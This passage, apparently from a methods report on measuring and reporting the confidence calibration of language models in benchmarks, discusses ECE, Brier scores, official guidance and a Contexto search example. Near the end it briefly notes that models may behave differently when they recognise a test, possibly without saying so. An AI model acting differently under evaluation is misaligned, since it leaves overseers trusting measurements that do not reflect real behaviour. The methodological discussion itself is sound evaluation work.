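*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) is a framework for choosing measures in biomedical image analysis based on the application. Users describe their problem in a "fingerprint" that covers what matters in practice and what the data are like, and a decision tree then leads them to suitable measures. Under this approach, a clinic that acts only on predictions with confidence above 99% would report the error rate for those predictions, since ECE could hide it. Maier-Hein and colleagues also warn against ignoring structure in the data, such as several images from one patient, and treating related benchmark questions as independent is the same mistake.

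Medicine has the most developed reporting rules. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. It treats calibration as a standard part of evaluating a model, together with discrimination (how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't) and clinical utility. It describes a plot with a smooth curve fitted to individual patients as the best way to assess calibration.

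Such a curve shows where a model is overconfident, which a single ECE value cannot. But even a perfectly calibrated model's curve bends by chance, as Riley and colleagues' simulations showed, so the curve needs an uncertainty band. If a language model states only a few confidence values, there is little data for fitting the curve between them.

A claim that two models are equally well calibrated needs one more item. Singh proposes five requirements for claims that two models are equivalent:

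1. Declare in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.
2. Test whether the difference is smaller than that.
3. Report how many questions the models disagree on.
4. Compare the number of questions with the number required.
5. Release the output for each question.

The minimum report already includes per-question data, but not a limit set in advance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a declared limit or public per-question outputs for the tasks behind the claim.

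In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 questions, but their grades differed on 17.7% of the questions. It took no further experiment to report this disagreement, or to report that showing equivalence to within two points would have taken about 2,730 questions.

### Official guidance

Standards bodies and government institutes now recommend many of the general items but offer little on calibration itself. The most recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This group of ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The guidance recommends that evaluators report standard errors or intervals and, where possible, use a power analysis to choose the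 number of questions. It also recommends recording the model version, the exact code version and full logs. It mentions calibration only for graders, recommending that evaluators check them for bias and calibration.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators who adjust prompts use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keep 20–30% for the final test, which could make calibration results less precise. On a 500-question benchmark, this split leaves 100 to 150 test questions, usually too few to detect a five-point average gap reliably. The network describes these percentages as a rule of thumb, so an evaluator who wants to measure calibration should first set aside enough test questions and then tune on the rest.

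In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark evaluations, and invited comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers statistical uncertainty and suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions. It does not cover asking a model for its confidence and comparing that with the outcomes. The Princeton researchers urged NIST to add this and to include calibration and proper scoring rules among its measures of reliability.

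NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to the document, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. The document deals with accuracy, but a calibration report should likewise state whether its interval applies to the benchmark or to the wider population.

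The international specification for testing classifiers, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), includes the McNemar test and corrections for multiple comparisons, but its contents list names no calibration measure. It has been due for revision since October 2025. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition under the same title in 2023.

General advice to report an interval can even do harm if evaluators follow it by applying the ordinary bootstrap to ECE.

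### A real example from evolutionary search

*Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) includes several of the items that other papers omit. In it, three language models played Contexto, a game that ranks each guess by how close it is in meaning to a hidden word. An evolutionary search kept the best guesses and prompted the model for variations on them. With each proposal, the model gave a probability that its word would rank in the top 100.

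| Model | Mean confidence | Success rate | Median ECE per run | Median AUROC per run | Occupied bins with fewer than 30 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 0.363 | 0.66 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.652 | 0.72 | 3 of 8 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 0.594 | 0.63 | 0 of 9 |

Pan and colleagues used ten equal-width bins and reported Brier scores as well as ECE. They resampled whole runs to compute their intervals, because proposals within a run build on one another.

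The sparse bins do not weaken the main result, because the models were overconfident in every occupied bin. Qwen's ECE over all proposals, 0.377, is therefore its mean confidence minus its success rate.

Null values, the ECEs a perfectly calibrated model would get on samples of the same size, are missing. The errors here are too large for that to matter, but without null values, the single-run ECEs of a better-calibrated model would be misleading. Qwen's 50 runs had only about 41 graded proposals each. On a run that short, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 would average an ECE of about 0.15.

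The 50 runs also used only ten hidden words, five times each. If some words are harder than others, the runs are not fully independent and the intervals are probably too narrow. The ranking of Qwen and Gemma still holds, because Qwen had the lower ECE for all ten words. If the two models were equally well calibrated, one of them would have the lower ECE on all ten words only about 0.2% of the time.

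### Leaderboards, private questions and cost

A leaderboard needs one number to sort by, and few readers would study ten items for each of 50 models. It can sort by a debiased calibration error, show the interval beside it, and put the other items on a linked page. The Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard could also rank models on calibration error by whether their intervals overlap, as it already does for accuracy.

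Some organisers keep their questions private so that developers cannot train on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. These organisers can still release each model's confidences and grades under random identifiers, without the questions or answers. If every model's file uses the same identifiers, readers can make paired comparisons between models.

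Publishing a file of each answer's confidence and correctness carries a risk when developers can submit repeatedly. A developer with logs of its model's answers could match their confidences to those in the file and learn which answers were right. The organiser could delay the release or give the file only to outside checkers. If it can do neither, it could publish the number of answers, mean confidence and accuracy for each confidence value or narrow bin. These figures are enough to calculate ECE, its null value and a debiased estimate, but not a paired difference.

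Cost limits sample size. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and lawyers checked, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. At that price per contract, the 3,100 items needed to detect a two-point average gap at 80% accuracy would cost about $12 million. An evaluator who can afford only 510 items can still publish the full minimum report, including the interval, and limit the claim to what the interval supports.

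### Replacing ECE with a proper scoring rule

Another proposal is to drop ECE and report only the Brier score, which needs no bins, has no small-sample bias, and works with ordinary standard errors and paired tests.

The better calibrated of two models can have the worse Brier score. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 100% confidence scores 0.05, while a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% scores 0.16. A user who took the first model's confidence literally would expect no mistakes, but on average one in 20 answers would be wrong.

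The Brier score is also a less sensitive test for overconfidence than comparing stated confidence with accuracy. Suppose a model always states 85% confidence and is right 80% of the time. Detecting the five-point gap directly takes about 500 questions. Detecting it from the Brier score takes about 2,000, because the model's score differs by only 0.0025 from the score it would have got by stating 80%.

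An evaluator choosing between models should give more weight to the Brier score, but one claiming that users can take stated confidences at face value should report a calibration error. The log score, another proper scoring rule, works poorly for stated confidences because one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes it infinite. Gemini 3.1 Pro's log score would have been infinite in Dai and Wang's tests.

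### What better reporting cannot fix

A complete report can still measure calibration on the wrong questions. Pan and colleagues found that Qwen's ECE was 0.377 with the evolutionary search and 0.421 without it. They attribute about 40% of the difference to which search states the model encountered, since some were harder than others. Even a precise measurement in one setting would have been wrong for the other. For clinical models, Collins and colleagues ask for test data that represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

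Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any signs of this, but cautions that a model can recognise a test without saying so.

Intervals don't reveal wrong grades either. In the comment to NIST, Princeton University researchers describe grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that made agents look overconfident when they had solved a task correctly. On a subset without the known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. Releasing grades helps outsiders find such errors only if they can also see the questions and answers.

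A modest sample of real cases can be more informative about a particular use than a large benchmark. A company whose application is right about 80% of the time could detect average overconfidence of five percentage points with 500 independent, correctly graded answers. A benchmark of 10,000 questions would measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy more precisely, but only for questions like those in the benchmark.
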